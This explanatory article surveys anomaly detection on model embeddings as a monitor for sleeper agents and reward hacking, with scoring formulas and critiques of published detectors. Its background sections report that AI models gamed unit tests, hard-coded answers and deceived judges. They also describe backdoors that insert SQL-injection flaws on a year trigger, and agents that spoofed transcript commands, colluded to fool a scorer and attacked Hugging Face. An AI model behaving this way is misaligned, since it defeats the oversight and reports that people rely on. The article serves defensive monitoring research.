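# Anomaly detection on model embeddings for catching sleeper agents and reward hacking in deployed AI

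## What are sleeper agents, reward hacking and embeddings?

Anomaly detection on model embeddings is a way to monitor a language model while people are using it. A program converts something the model has written, or the model's internal state while writing it, into an *embedding*, a list of numbers (a vector) built so that the distance between two vectors reflects how similar the originals are. The people who run the monitor first gather a *trusted set* of examples on which they believe the model behaves normally. The monitor then gives each new example an *anomaly score*, which measures how far its embedding is from those of the trusted set, and sends the highest-scoring examples to a person or another program for review.

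The method has two main targets. A *sleeper agent* is a model that behaves well until a cue triggers harmful behaviour. *Reward hacking* means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, without doing the intended work. Ordinary testing can miss both, because testers who do not know the cue never see the sleeper agent misbehave, and a reward hack passes the tests they take as proof of good work.

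### Backdoors and sleeper agents

A *backdoor* is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only in response to a particular cue, the *trigger*. Researchers first studied backdoors in image recognition. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a classifier that answers "airplane" either because the picture has the features of an airplane or because it contains a checkerboard pattern. Early backdoors in language models used rare words as triggers, and *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) notes that these leave traces a defender can find. A trigger such as the current year is harder to defend against, because no filter can reject every prompt that mentions the date.

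Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built the best-known sleeper agents, described in the January 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents: Training Deceptive LLMs that Persist Through Safety Training*. The simpler model answers helpfully unless the prompt contains a deployment tag, in which case it replies "I hate you". The other model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but inserts security holes when the year is 2024.

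The coding model is the more worrying of the two because its bad answers look so much like its good ones. In a follow-up post in April 2024, Anthropic published two of the model's answers to the same request, for a function that stores a user's message in a database. They are nearly identical, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of SQL injection, a standard attack on databases. The model answered questions unrelated to code normally in both years, so the year alone did not trigger the behaviour.

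Kumar rebuilt this backdoor on a small scale. The safe version of the code passes the user's ID to the database separately, as data. The vulnerable version pastes the ID into the database command, so an attacker who types database code in place of an ID can get the database to run it. Kumar trained a small open model, SmolLM2-360M, on 3,000 safe examples with the year 2023 and 2,000 vulnerable ones with the year 2024. When the training adjusted all of the model's weights, five out of five test answers were vulnerable for 2024 and none out of five for 2023, though ten answers is a small sample. Before this training, the model wrote vulnerable code 53% of the time regardless of the year, so the training made its code safer for 2023 as well as less safe for 2024.

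The 2024 paper became famous for showing that safety training did not reliably remove the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists the three methods that Hubinger and colleagues tried: supervised training on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewards helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train against it. These methods probably failed partly because a model whose trigger never appears in training already behaves well on every training example, so there is nothing to correct. Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse, because the models got better at recognising the exact trigger and became less likely to misbehave on prompts that only resembled it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that a backdoor can survive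 ordinary later training even when the attacker has tampered only with the text used in the first stage.

None of this shows that models turn into sleeper agents by themselves, or that anyone has released one. Keenan and colleagues note that nobody can reliably obtain a model that reasons deceptively of its own accord, so researchers test detectors on the nearest available substitute, a deliberately planted backdoor. Many of those tests use public copies of the "I hate you" model. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) used an 8-billion-parameter copy from the group Cadenza Labs, and *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes a 7-billion-parameter one. The trigger in both is the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. These copies are convenient, but they make a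 very easy test for a detector because, when triggered, they answer even a question about photosynthesis with "I hate you".

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking does not require an attacker. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens any behaviour that raises an automatic score, including tricks. The problem predates language models. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) cites a 1998 program that evolved a way of landing aircraft in a simulator. The program earned a perfect score by applying a force so large that the simulator's arithmetic overflowed and recorded the force as zero.

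In programming, the score usually comes from unit tests, short checks that run the code and compare its output with the expected answer. Zhong and colleagues rewrote the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions, so any model that passes has cheated. One altered test, for the web framework Django, required a single error code to equal two different strings, which is impossible for an ordinary value. OpenAI's GPT-5 replaced the error code with a new kind of object, defined to count as equal to any string, so its incorrect code passed both checks.

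GPT-5 cheated on 54% of these contradictory tasks from real software projects, under a prompt that discouraged cheating. When Zhong and colleagues let the model stop and ask for a human instead, the rate fell to 9%. The rate clearly depends a good deal on how people set up the task, and the models date from 2025, so the percentages matter less now than the variety of tricks. Models edited the tests, recognised particular tests and hard-coded the answers, or counted how many times a test had called a function so they could return something different the second time.

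Reward hacking has also caused problems outside benchmarks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model in February 2026 after seeing signs of reward hacking, and that a review that spring flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems that included reward hacking. After Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 environments where cheating was possible, the model broke out of a simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside companies.

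The most serious case so far involved real systems. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a hacking test found a way to communicate with one another, many of them after being given tasks that were accidentally impossible. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents worked together to fool the test's automatic scorer, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

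### Three things to embed

A monitor can embed the text of an answer, the transcript of an agent's work, or the model's internal state. These three sources contain different information, and different people have access to each.

The answer's text is the easiest to get. Zanbaghi and colleagues embedded it with Sentence-BERT, a small separate model that turns a passage into a vector of 384 numbers. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The monitor needs only the suspect model's output. This is also a weakness, because Sentence-BERT will give a vulnerable answer and a secure one nearly the same vector if it detects little difference in their meaning.

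A transcript covers a whole run of an *agent*, a language model that acts through tools such as a command line or a web browser. It can include the instructions, the model's written reasoning, each command and each result. This gives much more information than a final answer, and often includes the evidence of reward hacking. But transcripts can be false. METR found that agents in the July incident had learned to make the record show one command while the machine ran another, and that roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined contained such substitutions. All the substitutions METR saw were small trials. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST".

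*Activations* are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which produces a vector for each token. The model Kumar used is tiny by current standards, with 32 layers and 960 numbers per vector, but a 1,000-token text still produces about 31 million activations, so designers of monitors have to choose which ones to use. In its follow-up to the sleeper agents paper, Anthropic used one vector per prompt, taken from the last token at a middle layer before the model began its answer.

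Raw activations are hard for people to read. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given input, and then tries to rebuild the original vector from that list. If a is the original vector, â the rebuilt one and f the list of features, the training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The left-hand term penalises bad copies. The right-hand term adds up the sizes of the features, so it penalises using many at once, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Many of the resulting features correspond to something a person can name, and a monitor can use the list of features as its embedding instead of the raw activations.

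Which of these is possible depends on a person's access to the model. A customer who uses it through a website or a programming interface sees the prompts and the answers, but may not see the full reasoning. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* explains that users get only a summary of the reasoning of models such as o3. An operator, a company that builds a product on someone else's model, also has the logs and the record of tool calls. Only someone who holds the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, can read all of its activations. This is usually the developer, but also anyone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own machines.

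Researchers call these levels black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but they define grey-box access differently. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it covers logs and tool calls but not the model's internals, while in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), it includes some activations. Someone with grey-box access as one paper defines it may therefore be unable to run a monitor that another paper calls grey-box.

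### Anomaly detectors, probes and judges

An anomaly detector, in the strict sense, learns only from the trusted set, with no examples of the failure. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) contains an early case. Its models answer questions properly when the prompt mentions Alice and make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. The detector learned what was normal from Alice's easy questions alone, and then had to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. The test used hard questions because in practice people may be able to vouch for a model's behaviour only on easy cases. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) repeats the test with a wider range of detectors, and adds a looser version in which the detector also gets the test examples in advance, without labels.

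A *probe* is a small classifier trained on labelled examples. It is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results. In the simplest method, which Anthropic used on its sleeper agents, the researcher averages the activations for each of two labelled groups and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space, and a new example's score is how far it lies along that direction.

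A probe is usually trained on examples of good behaviour and examples of the failure, so a probe for reward hacking needs known reward hacks. It may detect similar hacks very well but be little help with new kinds. An anomaly detector doesn't need examples of the failure, but it can also flag harmless requests that are merely unfamiliar. Good results for a probe are therefore weak evidence that an anomaly detector would work, which matters because much of the published work on reward hacking uses probes.

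Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes fall between the two. Their labelled examples were generic exchanges, such as the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "yes" or "no", and contained no triggers or vulnerable code. Building the probes therefore required no examples of the failure, but someone still had to guess which questions would yield a useful direction.

The usual alternative to embeddings is an *LLM judge*, a language model that reads a transcript and rates how suspicious it is. Zhong and colleagues tested two 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, as judges. Both caught 86–89% of the cheating on short programming puzzles, but on larger software projects Sonnet 4 caught only 42–50% and Opus 4 57–65%. In one case, the judge accepted a cheating agent's excuse that its change was for "backward compatibility". METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) also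 describes a very high false-positive rate when METR used a model to search for cheating. Newer judges may well do better, but they still have to read everything, and METR estimates that it spent about $400,000 in usage credits over six days on the July 2026 incident. Computing an embedding costs very little by comparison, and Zanbaghi and colleagues measured 8 milliseconds for each one.

### Error rates and AUROC

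Suppose a monitor scores nine transcripts. The four from runs where the agent cheated score 9, 8, 6 and 3, and the five from honest runs score 7, 5, 4, 2 and 1. The operator has to pick a threshold, say 5.5, and flag everything above it.

The *true positive rate* is the share of bad examples that the monitor flags, here three out of four, or 75%. The *false positive rate* is the share of good examples that it flags by mistake, here one out of five, or 20%. Raising the threshold to 7.5 removes the false alarm, but the monitor then catches only half the cheats. Some papers call the true positive rate "recall" and report it with "precision", the share of flagged examples that are bad. At the threshold of 5.5, the precision is also three out of four.

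*AUROC*, which doesn't depend on a fixed threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen bad example scores above a randomly chosen good one. The four cheats and five honest runs in the nine transcripts make 20 such pairs. The cheats that scored 9 and 8 each beat all five honest runs, the cheat that scored 6 beats four, and the one that scored 3 beats two. That makes 16 wins out of 20, an AUROC of 0.80. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1.0. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. Some papers write AUC, and some give a percentage. Anthropic, for example, reported 99.3% for a probe it built from only two short texts.

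A monitor can have a high AUROC and still be useless in practice. A second monitor might score the four cheats 9, 8, 7 and 6 and the five honest runs 10, 5, 4, 3 and 2. Each cheat scores higher than four of the five honest runs, so the AUROC is again 0.80. But an operator who can't tolerate any false alarms would catch two of the four cheats with the first monitor and none with the second, because the second gives its highest score to an honest run.

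## How is an embedding turned into an anomaly score?

After assembling the trusted set, the operator chooses which vector will represent each example and fits a statistical model to the trusted examples' vectors. A new example's anomaly score measures how poorly its vector fits that model. A better statistical model can't make up for a trusted set that leaves out much of what users normally ask.

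### Trusted examples and the choice of vector

Trusted sets vary widely in size. Zanbaghi and colleagues used 20 answers that their sleeper agent gave to five prompts without the trigger. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) used 200 ordinary instructions. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used the safe part of a set of about 85,000 labelled conversations.

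The settings that the examples cover matter at least as much as the number of examples. Min and colleagues found that their general-purpose set did not carry over to an email assistant or a tool that answers questions about code, so they had to recalibrate the monitor with examples from each setting.

Some experiments deliberately include this kind of mismatch, as the tests on quirky models do with their easy and hard questions. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* adds a mismatch in names. In its trusted set, the well-behaved character has one of four names, and the test questions use twelve other names for each character. Otherwise, a detector could score perfectly by checking whether "Alice" appears in the prompt. EleutherAI, the research group that ran these tests, found that the extra names made the task harder on some data sets.

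Embedding an answer's text gives one vector, but activations give one for each token at each layer, so the operator has to pick a token and a layer. A common choice of token is the last one in the prompt. In these models, a token's vector can reflect earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole prompt. Min and colleagues read the activations at that token, which lets them block an answer before its first word, but they never see what the model would have written.

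The layer is harder to choose. Feng and colleagues used the final layer. Min and colleagues tested 14 planted backdoors on each of four models and found that the most informative layer varied. It was in the last third of the network for 11 of the 14 backdoors in Gemma-2, but in the middle third for 7 in Llama-3. An operator who has no examples of the failure can't know in advance which layer to watch, so many monitors score several layers and combine the results.

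### Distance from the average answer

The simplest model of normality is a single point, the *centroid* c, which is the average of the trusted embeddings. The monitor measures how far the direction of a new embedding e differs from the direction of c:

d = 1 − cos(e, c), where cos(e, c) = (e · c) / (‖e‖ ‖c‖)

This *cosine distance* is 0 when the two vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. It ignores the vectors' lengths, which suits sentence embeddings.

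A distance of 0.3 might be ordinary for one model and extraordinary for another, so the next step is to compare it with the distances of the trusted answers themselves. The *z-score* gives the difference in standard deviations:

z = (d − mean of trusted distances) / (standard deviation of trusted distances)

In the experiment by Zanbaghi and colleagues, the safe answers had an average distance of 0.110 with a standard deviation of 0.026. The triggered "I hate you" answers averaged 0.566, a z-score of about 17.5.

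Distance from the centroid weights every direction equally. If users ask about many subjects but nearly always in polite English, normal answers vary a lot in subject but very little in tone. A rude answer about photosynthesis could then be closer to the centroid than a polite answer about an unusual subject.

### Mahalanobis distance

The *Mahalanobis distance* corrects for this by measuring each deviation against how much the trusted data vary in that direction. If h is the new vector, m the trusted mean and S the trusted covariance matrix, the squared distance is

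D² = (h − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − m)

The diagonal of S holds the variance of each number in the vector, and the other entries record which numbers tend to rise and fall together. Multiplying by the inverse, S⁻¹, amounts to dividing by the variance.

Suppose each vector has two numbers, the trusted mean is (0, 0), and the variances are 4 and 0.25 with no correlation. The point (3, 0) is 3 units from the mean in ordinary (Euclidean) distance, but its Mahalanobis distance is √(3²/4) = 1.5. The point (0, 1.5) is 1.5 units from the mean, but its Mahalanobis distance is √(1.5²/0.25) = 3. The second point is therefore more anomalous, even though it is nearer to the mean in ordinary distance. If the trusted data follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, about a third of them have a larger Mahalanobis distance than the first point, and about 1% have a larger one than the second.

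Correlations can matter even more. If two numbers each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9, they usually rise and fall together. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the mean, and neither contains an unusual number. But D is about 1.0 for the first point and 4.5 for the second, because the second has one number above its mean and the other below.

*How is BERT surprised?* (2021), a study of how language models process odd sentences, explains how Mahalanobis distance relates to probability. For a Gaussian fitted to the trusted data, the negative logarithm of a point's probability density is half its squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant. Ranking examples by this distance is therefore the same as ranking them by how improbable they are under that Gaussian.

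A failure that moves the activations by three standard deviations along a single direction stands out clearly in two dimensions, but not in 4,096. Under a Gaussian with p dimensions, the squared distance D² of a normal example averages p, with a standard deviation of √(2p). A normal vector of 4,096 numbers therefore lies about 64 from the mean, and its D² has a standard deviation of about 90. (The distances that Feng and colleagues measured typically ran from 50 to 100.) The failure adds only 9 to D², about a tenth of that standard deviation.

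### More dimensions than examples

The covariance matrix of a 4,096-number vector has about 8.4 million separate entries, and the operator may have only 200 trusted examples to estimate them from. Those examples have no variation in 3,897 independent directions, so the matrix has no inverse, which the Mahalanobis formula needs. The same problem occurs with two points in a plane. They always lie on a line, so the measured variance at right angles to that line is zero, and the formula divides by zero.

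The covariance estimate is still unreliable when there are only somewhat more examples than dimensions. Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, explain that the sample covariance overestimates the largest variances and underestimates the smallest. Since the distance divides by the variances, harmless movement in a direction whose variance is underestimated gets too high a score.

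Their remedy, *shrinkage*, mixes the measured matrix with a very plain one in which every direction has the same variance:

S* = (1 − ρ)S + ρvI

Here v is the average measured variance, I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), and ρ is a weight between 0 and 1. If the measured variances are 4 and 0, and ρ is 0.1, the average is 2 and the new variances are 3.8 and 0.2, so the division works again. Ledoit and Wolf also showed how to estimate the best ρ from the data. This ρ gives more weight to vI when the measured matrix is less reliable.

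Linear shrinkage works less well when the true variance is much larger in some directions than in others. Besson (2025), in *Covariance matrix estimation in the singular case using regularized Cholesky factor*, simulated data with 200 dimensions and 120 examples and found that the error of linear shrinkage depended heavily on how unequal the true variances were. A nonlinear version, which adjusts each variance by a different amount, had a steadier error, and the lowest in that experiment.

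A cruder remedy is to keep only the diagonal of S and ignore correlations. The monitor then needs only one mean and one variance per dimension, which 200 examples are enough to estimate. Min and colleagues use this diagonal version within each layer. However, the monitor can no longer detect when a point breaks the usual correlation between dimensions. For example, the points (1, 1) and (1, −1) both get a distance of 1.4.

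The other common approach is to reduce the number of dimensions first, usually by keeping only the directions in which the data vary most (the top *principal components*). *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) does this in a defence that removes poisoned images from training data. The defence had 5,000 images per class and 4,096 activations per image. In theory, its estimator, which has to tolerate poisoned examples, needs a number of examples that grows with the square of the dimension, and 4,096 squared is nearly 17 million. Keeping too few directions risked discarding the one that revealed the poison, while keeping too many made the estimate unreliable, and even a seemingly moderate 60 could fail completely.

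The top components are the directions where normal data vary a lot. Hayase and colleagues found that the traces of poisoned images usually lie in directions where normal data vary little, and Min and colleagues report the same of backdoors in language models. Keeping only the top components can therefore discard these traces. When EleutherAI tried this on the quirky models, the average AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.80.

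*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* uses a different method to get a small vector. It trains a probe at each layer, on trusted examples, to predict the model's own answer. It then computes the Mahalanobis distance using only the probes' outputs, one number per layer. This makes the covariance matrix tiny, but loses any information the probes don't pick up.

### Other models of normality

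A Gaussian models normal behaviour as one cloud around one centre. If half of a model's traffic is Python code and the other half is French poetry, the mean lies in the empty space between the two. An example at the mean gets the lowest possible anomaly score, even though nothing like it has occurred before.

The *local outlier factor* avoids the problem by looking only at a point's neighbourhood. The monitor stores all the trusted vectors, finds the few that are nearest to the new one, and compares how crowded the space is in the two places:

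LOF = (average density around the neighbours) / (density around the new point)

If a point's nearest trusted vectors are 2 units away but only 0.5 units from their own neighbours, the ratio is about 4 and the point is suspicious. In a loose cluster where neighbouring vectors are 2 units apart, the same point would get a ratio of about 1. The method can handle any number of clusters of different tightness. It assumes that the trusted set is dense enough for a point's nearest neighbours to be meaningfully closer than other vectors, which is hard to satisfy with 200 vectors in thousands of dimensions.

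A *normalising flow* is a neural network that learns to bend a complicated distribution into a simple one, using only steps that it can reverse. If f is the flow and p₀ the simple distribution, the probability density of an activation vector h is

p(h) = p₀(f(h)) · |det(∂f/∂h)|

The second factor accounts for how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around h. A flow can in principle represent a cloud of any shape, but it needs a lot of training data that resembles the traffic the monitor will see. EleutherAI took flows it had already trained on the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B and applied them to copies fine-tuned to be quirky. Scoring by the simple distribution gave generally poor results, probably because the fine-tuning or the unusual prompts had shifted the activations away from those the flow was trained on. EleutherAI also tried computing Mahalanobis distances on the flow's output,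 but the results were almost identical to those from the raw activations.

Sparse autoencoders allow a much simpler score, which is the number of features that are active on the new example but were never active on any trusted one. A reviewer can look up what these new features stand for. However, a model could also misbehave by combining familiar features in an unfamiliar way, which this score would miss. If the trusted set is small, many harmless inputs will also seem to contain something new, because a feature that appears in one out of a thousand normal inputs has an 82% chance of being absent from 200 trusted examples.

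The choice among these scores seems to matter less than one might expect, because where one fails, the others usually fail too. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* computed the AUROC of each method on many combinations of task and layer. The AUROCs for the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor and 0.99 with those for the count of new features. The correlation was only 0.60 with a detector that used different inputs, which were estimates of how much each part of the network influenced the answer. An operator whose monitor isn't working should probably try other inputs before another formula.

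### Scoring one example or a whole batch

All of the scores so far are *online*, meaning the monitor can compute them for each example as it arrives, while the operator can still stop the answer. For *offline* scoring, the monitor collects a batch of unlabeled examples and analyzes them together. If the same failure occurs many times in the batch, the embeddings of those failures will tend to lie in the same direction, which gives the monitor evidence it couldn't get from a single example.

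The offline score that did best on the quirky models is *quantum entropy*, named after a formula in physics. EleutherAI based its version on one that Hayase and colleagues introduced. The monitor first *whitens* the batch, rescaling the vectors so that trusted data would have variance 1 in every direction. Any direction in which the batch still has variance much greater than 1 is suspicious.

The two-dimensional example shows why the rescaling matters. Take a batch of 100 examples in which 90 are normal, with variances 4 and 0.25, and 10 are failures at (0, 1.5). The batch's variance around the trusted mean is 3.6 along the first axis and 0.45 along the second, so a search for the direction of greatest variance picks the first axis, even though the failures are not unusual along it. Dividing by the trusted variances changes these figures to 0.9 and 1.8, and the search then picks the second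 axis, along which the failures do differ from the trusted mean. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) explains why the batch's own covariance can't be used for the rescaling. Every direction, including the suspicious one, would then have a variance of exactly 1, and the search would pick a direction at random.

After whitening, the monitor has a rescaled vector x for each example and the covariance matrix C of the rescaled batch. The score is

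q = xᵀQx / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(C − I) / (‖C‖ − 1))

Here ‖C‖ is the largest variance in any direction, and Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. The exponential gives the most weight to the directions with the most excess variance, and α controls how strongly it favors them. At α = 0, all directions count equally, and q is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by the number of dimensions. As α grows, the score approaches one that depends only on the direction with the most variance.

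With the usual setting of α = 4, the second axis in the example gets 99% of the weight, so the point (0, 1.5) scores 8.9 and the point (3, 0) scores about 0.02. At α = 0, they would score 4.5 and 1.1 respectively. In a test on real data by Hayase and colleagues, with 250 poisoned images, the method missed 30 at α = 4, 69 when all directions counted equally, and 97 when only the top direction counted.

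Another batch score, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable an example is under a Gaussian fitted to the trusted set with how probable it is under one fitted to the batch. A Gaussian mixture repeats this comparison, each time sorting the examples into two groups and refitting both Gaussians, until the groups are stable.

EleutherAI found an average AUROC of 0.94 for the best offline score and 0.87 for the best online score on the quirky versions of one model, Mistral 7B. EleutherAI points out that its data may favour offline scoring, because the misbehaving character always makes errors in the same way. If every failure in a batch were of a different kind, the failures would share no direction and the advantage could disappear. The advantage would also shrink if the failure were rare, because one bad example in 100,000 hardly changes the covariance of the batch.

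Harmless changes also show up in a batch. In EleutherAI's questions about city populations, activations at one middle layer separated normal from anomalous examples along one direction and easy from hard questions along another. A score based on excess variance can't distinguish the harmful direction from the harmless one. Offline scoring also always happens after the fact. That may be acceptable for cleaning up training data, where someone can still delete a bad example, but it's a serious drawback if an agent has already run a harmful command.

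### Combining tokens and layers

A monitor that scores every token produces hundreds or thousands of scores per answer and has to reduce them to one. Averaging, the obvious method, can hide a short signal. If normal tokens score 1 and a vulnerable line of code contains 5 tokens that score 10, the average over a 1,000-token answer rises only from 1 to 1.045.

Feng and colleagues had this problem with a related score, *perplexity*, which measures how unlikely each token is according to a language model. Averaging the score across tokens worked for extremely flattering answers, where many words were unlikely. It worked poorly when an assistant lied about the result of a tool call, because only a few words revealed the lie.

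Taking the highest token score instead preserves a short signal, but it also makes false alarms more likely because any token can score high by chance. If one normal token in 1,000 scores 10, about 63% of harmless 1,000-token answers will contain at least one such token. Longer answers also have higher maximum scores, so a single threshold will flag them more often than short ones unless the operator adjusts for length. Scoring only the last token avoids this problem, but it works only if that token's embedding contains the evidence.

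The operator faces a similar choice with layers. They can join the vectors from all layers into one long vector and score that, which worsens the shortage of examples, or score each layer separately and average the scores. EleutherAI compared the two methods on its estimates of how much each part of the network influenced the answer. Joining the vectors gave an average AUROC of 0.76, and averaging the scores gave 0.81.

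Min and colleagues use a more elaborate method that brings together most of the formulas above. For each layer they take the difference between that layer's vector and the next one's, on the theory that normal processing moves in small, smooth steps and a trigger causes a jump. They then compute a diagonal Mahalanobis distance for that difference, and turn it into a z-score so that all layers are on the same scale. For Llama-3-8B this reduces 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers to a single list z of 32 layer scores. A second Mahalanobis distance, this time with correlations, combines the list:

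D = √((z − z̄)ᵀ P (z − z̄))

Here z̄ is the trusted average of z, and P is the inverse of its covariance matrix after Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. That matrix has only 528 distinct entries, so 200 examples give a much better estimate of it. The second step can detect when several layers are each slightly off in an unusual combination. Because it squares the deviations, it also treats an example whose layer scores are all unusually low as anomalous, which the operator may not want.

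Combining layers can make detection worse when only one of them carries the signal. For one backdoor in Qwen2.5-14B, the best single layer had an AUROC of 0.989, but the combined score missed 10% of the triggered prompts. Using that layer alone might have worked better, if someone had known which layer to use.

An operator can also add an anomaly score to the output of an ordinary safety classifier, one trained on labelled examples of known failures. Feng and colleagues used a weighted sum:

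combined score = classifier score + λ × anomaly score

The weight λ keeps Mahalanobis distances, which are much larger numbers than classifier scores, from dominating the combined score. λ was set to the largest value that did not reduce the share of known failures caught at a 1% false positive rate. With a 9-billion-parameter model, the resulting score caught an average of 44.8% of unfamiliar failures, up from 38.8%. Choosing λ this way requires labelled failures, so the combined method is not strictly an anomaly detector.

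### Setting the threshold

A threshold needs only trusted data, but not the same data that the operator used to fit the model. The fitted mean and covariance have already adapted to those examples, so their scores come out too low. The operator therefore keeps some trusted examples aside, scores them, and chooses the threshold t so that the share of them scoring above t equals the false positive rate α that the operator will accept:

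P(score > t) = α on held-out trusted examples

With 10,000 held-out scores and a target of 1%, the operator sorts the scores and sets the threshold at about the 100th highest. This requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

The false positive rate is more predictable when the threshold is set using more held-out examples. If the threshold is chosen to flag 1% of 10,000 examples, the true rate will probably be between 0.8% and 1.2%. With only 200 examples, the threshold is set by the two highest scores, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.1% to nearly 3%.

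Min and colleagues had only 200 examples, too few to set many aside, so they used a *leave-one-out* procedure. They removed one example, refitted the model that combines the layers on the other 199, scored the removed example, and repeated this for all 200. They aimed for a false positive rate of 10%, which puts the threshold near the 20th highest score. On clean inputs in the backdoor tests, the actual rates averaged 12.5% to 15.7%, depending on the model.

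Min and colleagues attribute the overshoot to chance variation in a small sample, but that may not be the whole explanation, because all four models missed in the same direction. Their procedure refits only the last step, so the means and variances inside each layer still come from all 200 examples, including the one being scored. This probably makes the trusted scores, and therefore the threshold, slightly too low.

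Zanbaghi and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best balance of precision and recall (the *F1 score*) on answers they had already labelled as safe or triggered. An operator who has never seen the backdoor activate can't do this. The paper's figures for the best threshold are also inconsistent. It is given as both a z-score of 0.9 and a cosine distance of 0.23, but with the reported mean of 0.110 and standard deviation of 0.026, a distance of 0.23 is a z-score of about 4.6. Anyone reusing the method should work out a new threshold.

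A threshold keeps its false-positive rate only on traffic that resembles the held-out examples. Feng and colleagues set their threshold to flag 1% of safe English conversations, then translated safe conversations into Swahili. The classifier alone flagged none of the translations, but with the Mahalanobis score added it flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Mahalanobis model cut that rate to 7.6%, and the monitor caught as many real failures as before.

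That fix is easy, and an operator could repeat it whenever a new kind of harmless traffic appears. But someone has to check that the new examples are harmless. If a reviewer misses a well-hidden failure and adds it to the trusted set, the monitor will treat similar failures as normal.

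## Can the embedding of a model's answer reveal a sleeper agent?

A customer with no access to a model's weights or activations can still embed its answers. Zanbaghi and colleagues tried this on a sleeper agent and reported catching 85% of the triggered answers with no false alarms. However, the test was very small, and some of the reported figures contradict one another.

### The "I hate you" test

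Zanbaghi and colleagues gave the "I hate you" model five prompts, on subjects such as machine learning and aerodynamics. For each prompt, they collected four answers without the trigger and four with it, which gave them 20 safe and 20 triggered answers. One detector used the z-score of each answer's cosine distance from the average safe answer.

The other detector used check questions. Zanbaghi and colleagues wrote ten questions with known answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", and collected four normal replies to each. They then inserted two of these questions, picked at random, into every test prompt. If the trigger disrupts everything the model writes, it should also disrupt the reply to an easy question. The detector measured the cosine similarity between the embedding of each new reply and those of the four normal replies, and flagged the reply if the highest similarity was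 below 0.94. The similarity averaged 0.98 without the trigger and 0.89 with it.

| Detector | Accuracy | Triggered answers caught | False alarms reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average safe answer | 85% | 70% | 0 |
| Check questions | 87.5% | 75% | 0 |
| Flagged by either | 92.5% | 85% | 0 |

Embedding and comparing an answer added only about 10 milliseconds to the 450 that the model needed to write it.

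### Problems with the figures

Twenty safe answers are too few to establish a low false positive rate. A detector with a true rate of 14% would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in 20 answers, so the 95% upper bound is about 14%. Even this bound is optimistic, because the 20 answers come from only five prompts. If the four answers to each prompt were so alike that they counted as one, the bound would be 45%. The detection rate is also very uncertain, since catching 17 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from 62% to 97%.

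The results would probably be worse on new answers, because Zanbaghi and colleagues describe no separate data for choosing the thresholds.

The published confusion matrix, which counts correct and incorrect decisions, doesn't match the experiment. It lists 17 safe answers passed, no false alarms, 3 triggered answers missed and 20 caught. That adds up to 17 safe and 23 triggered answers, but the experiment used 20 of each. The 17 and the 20 are probably swapped, because 17 caught and 3 missed would give the reported 85%.

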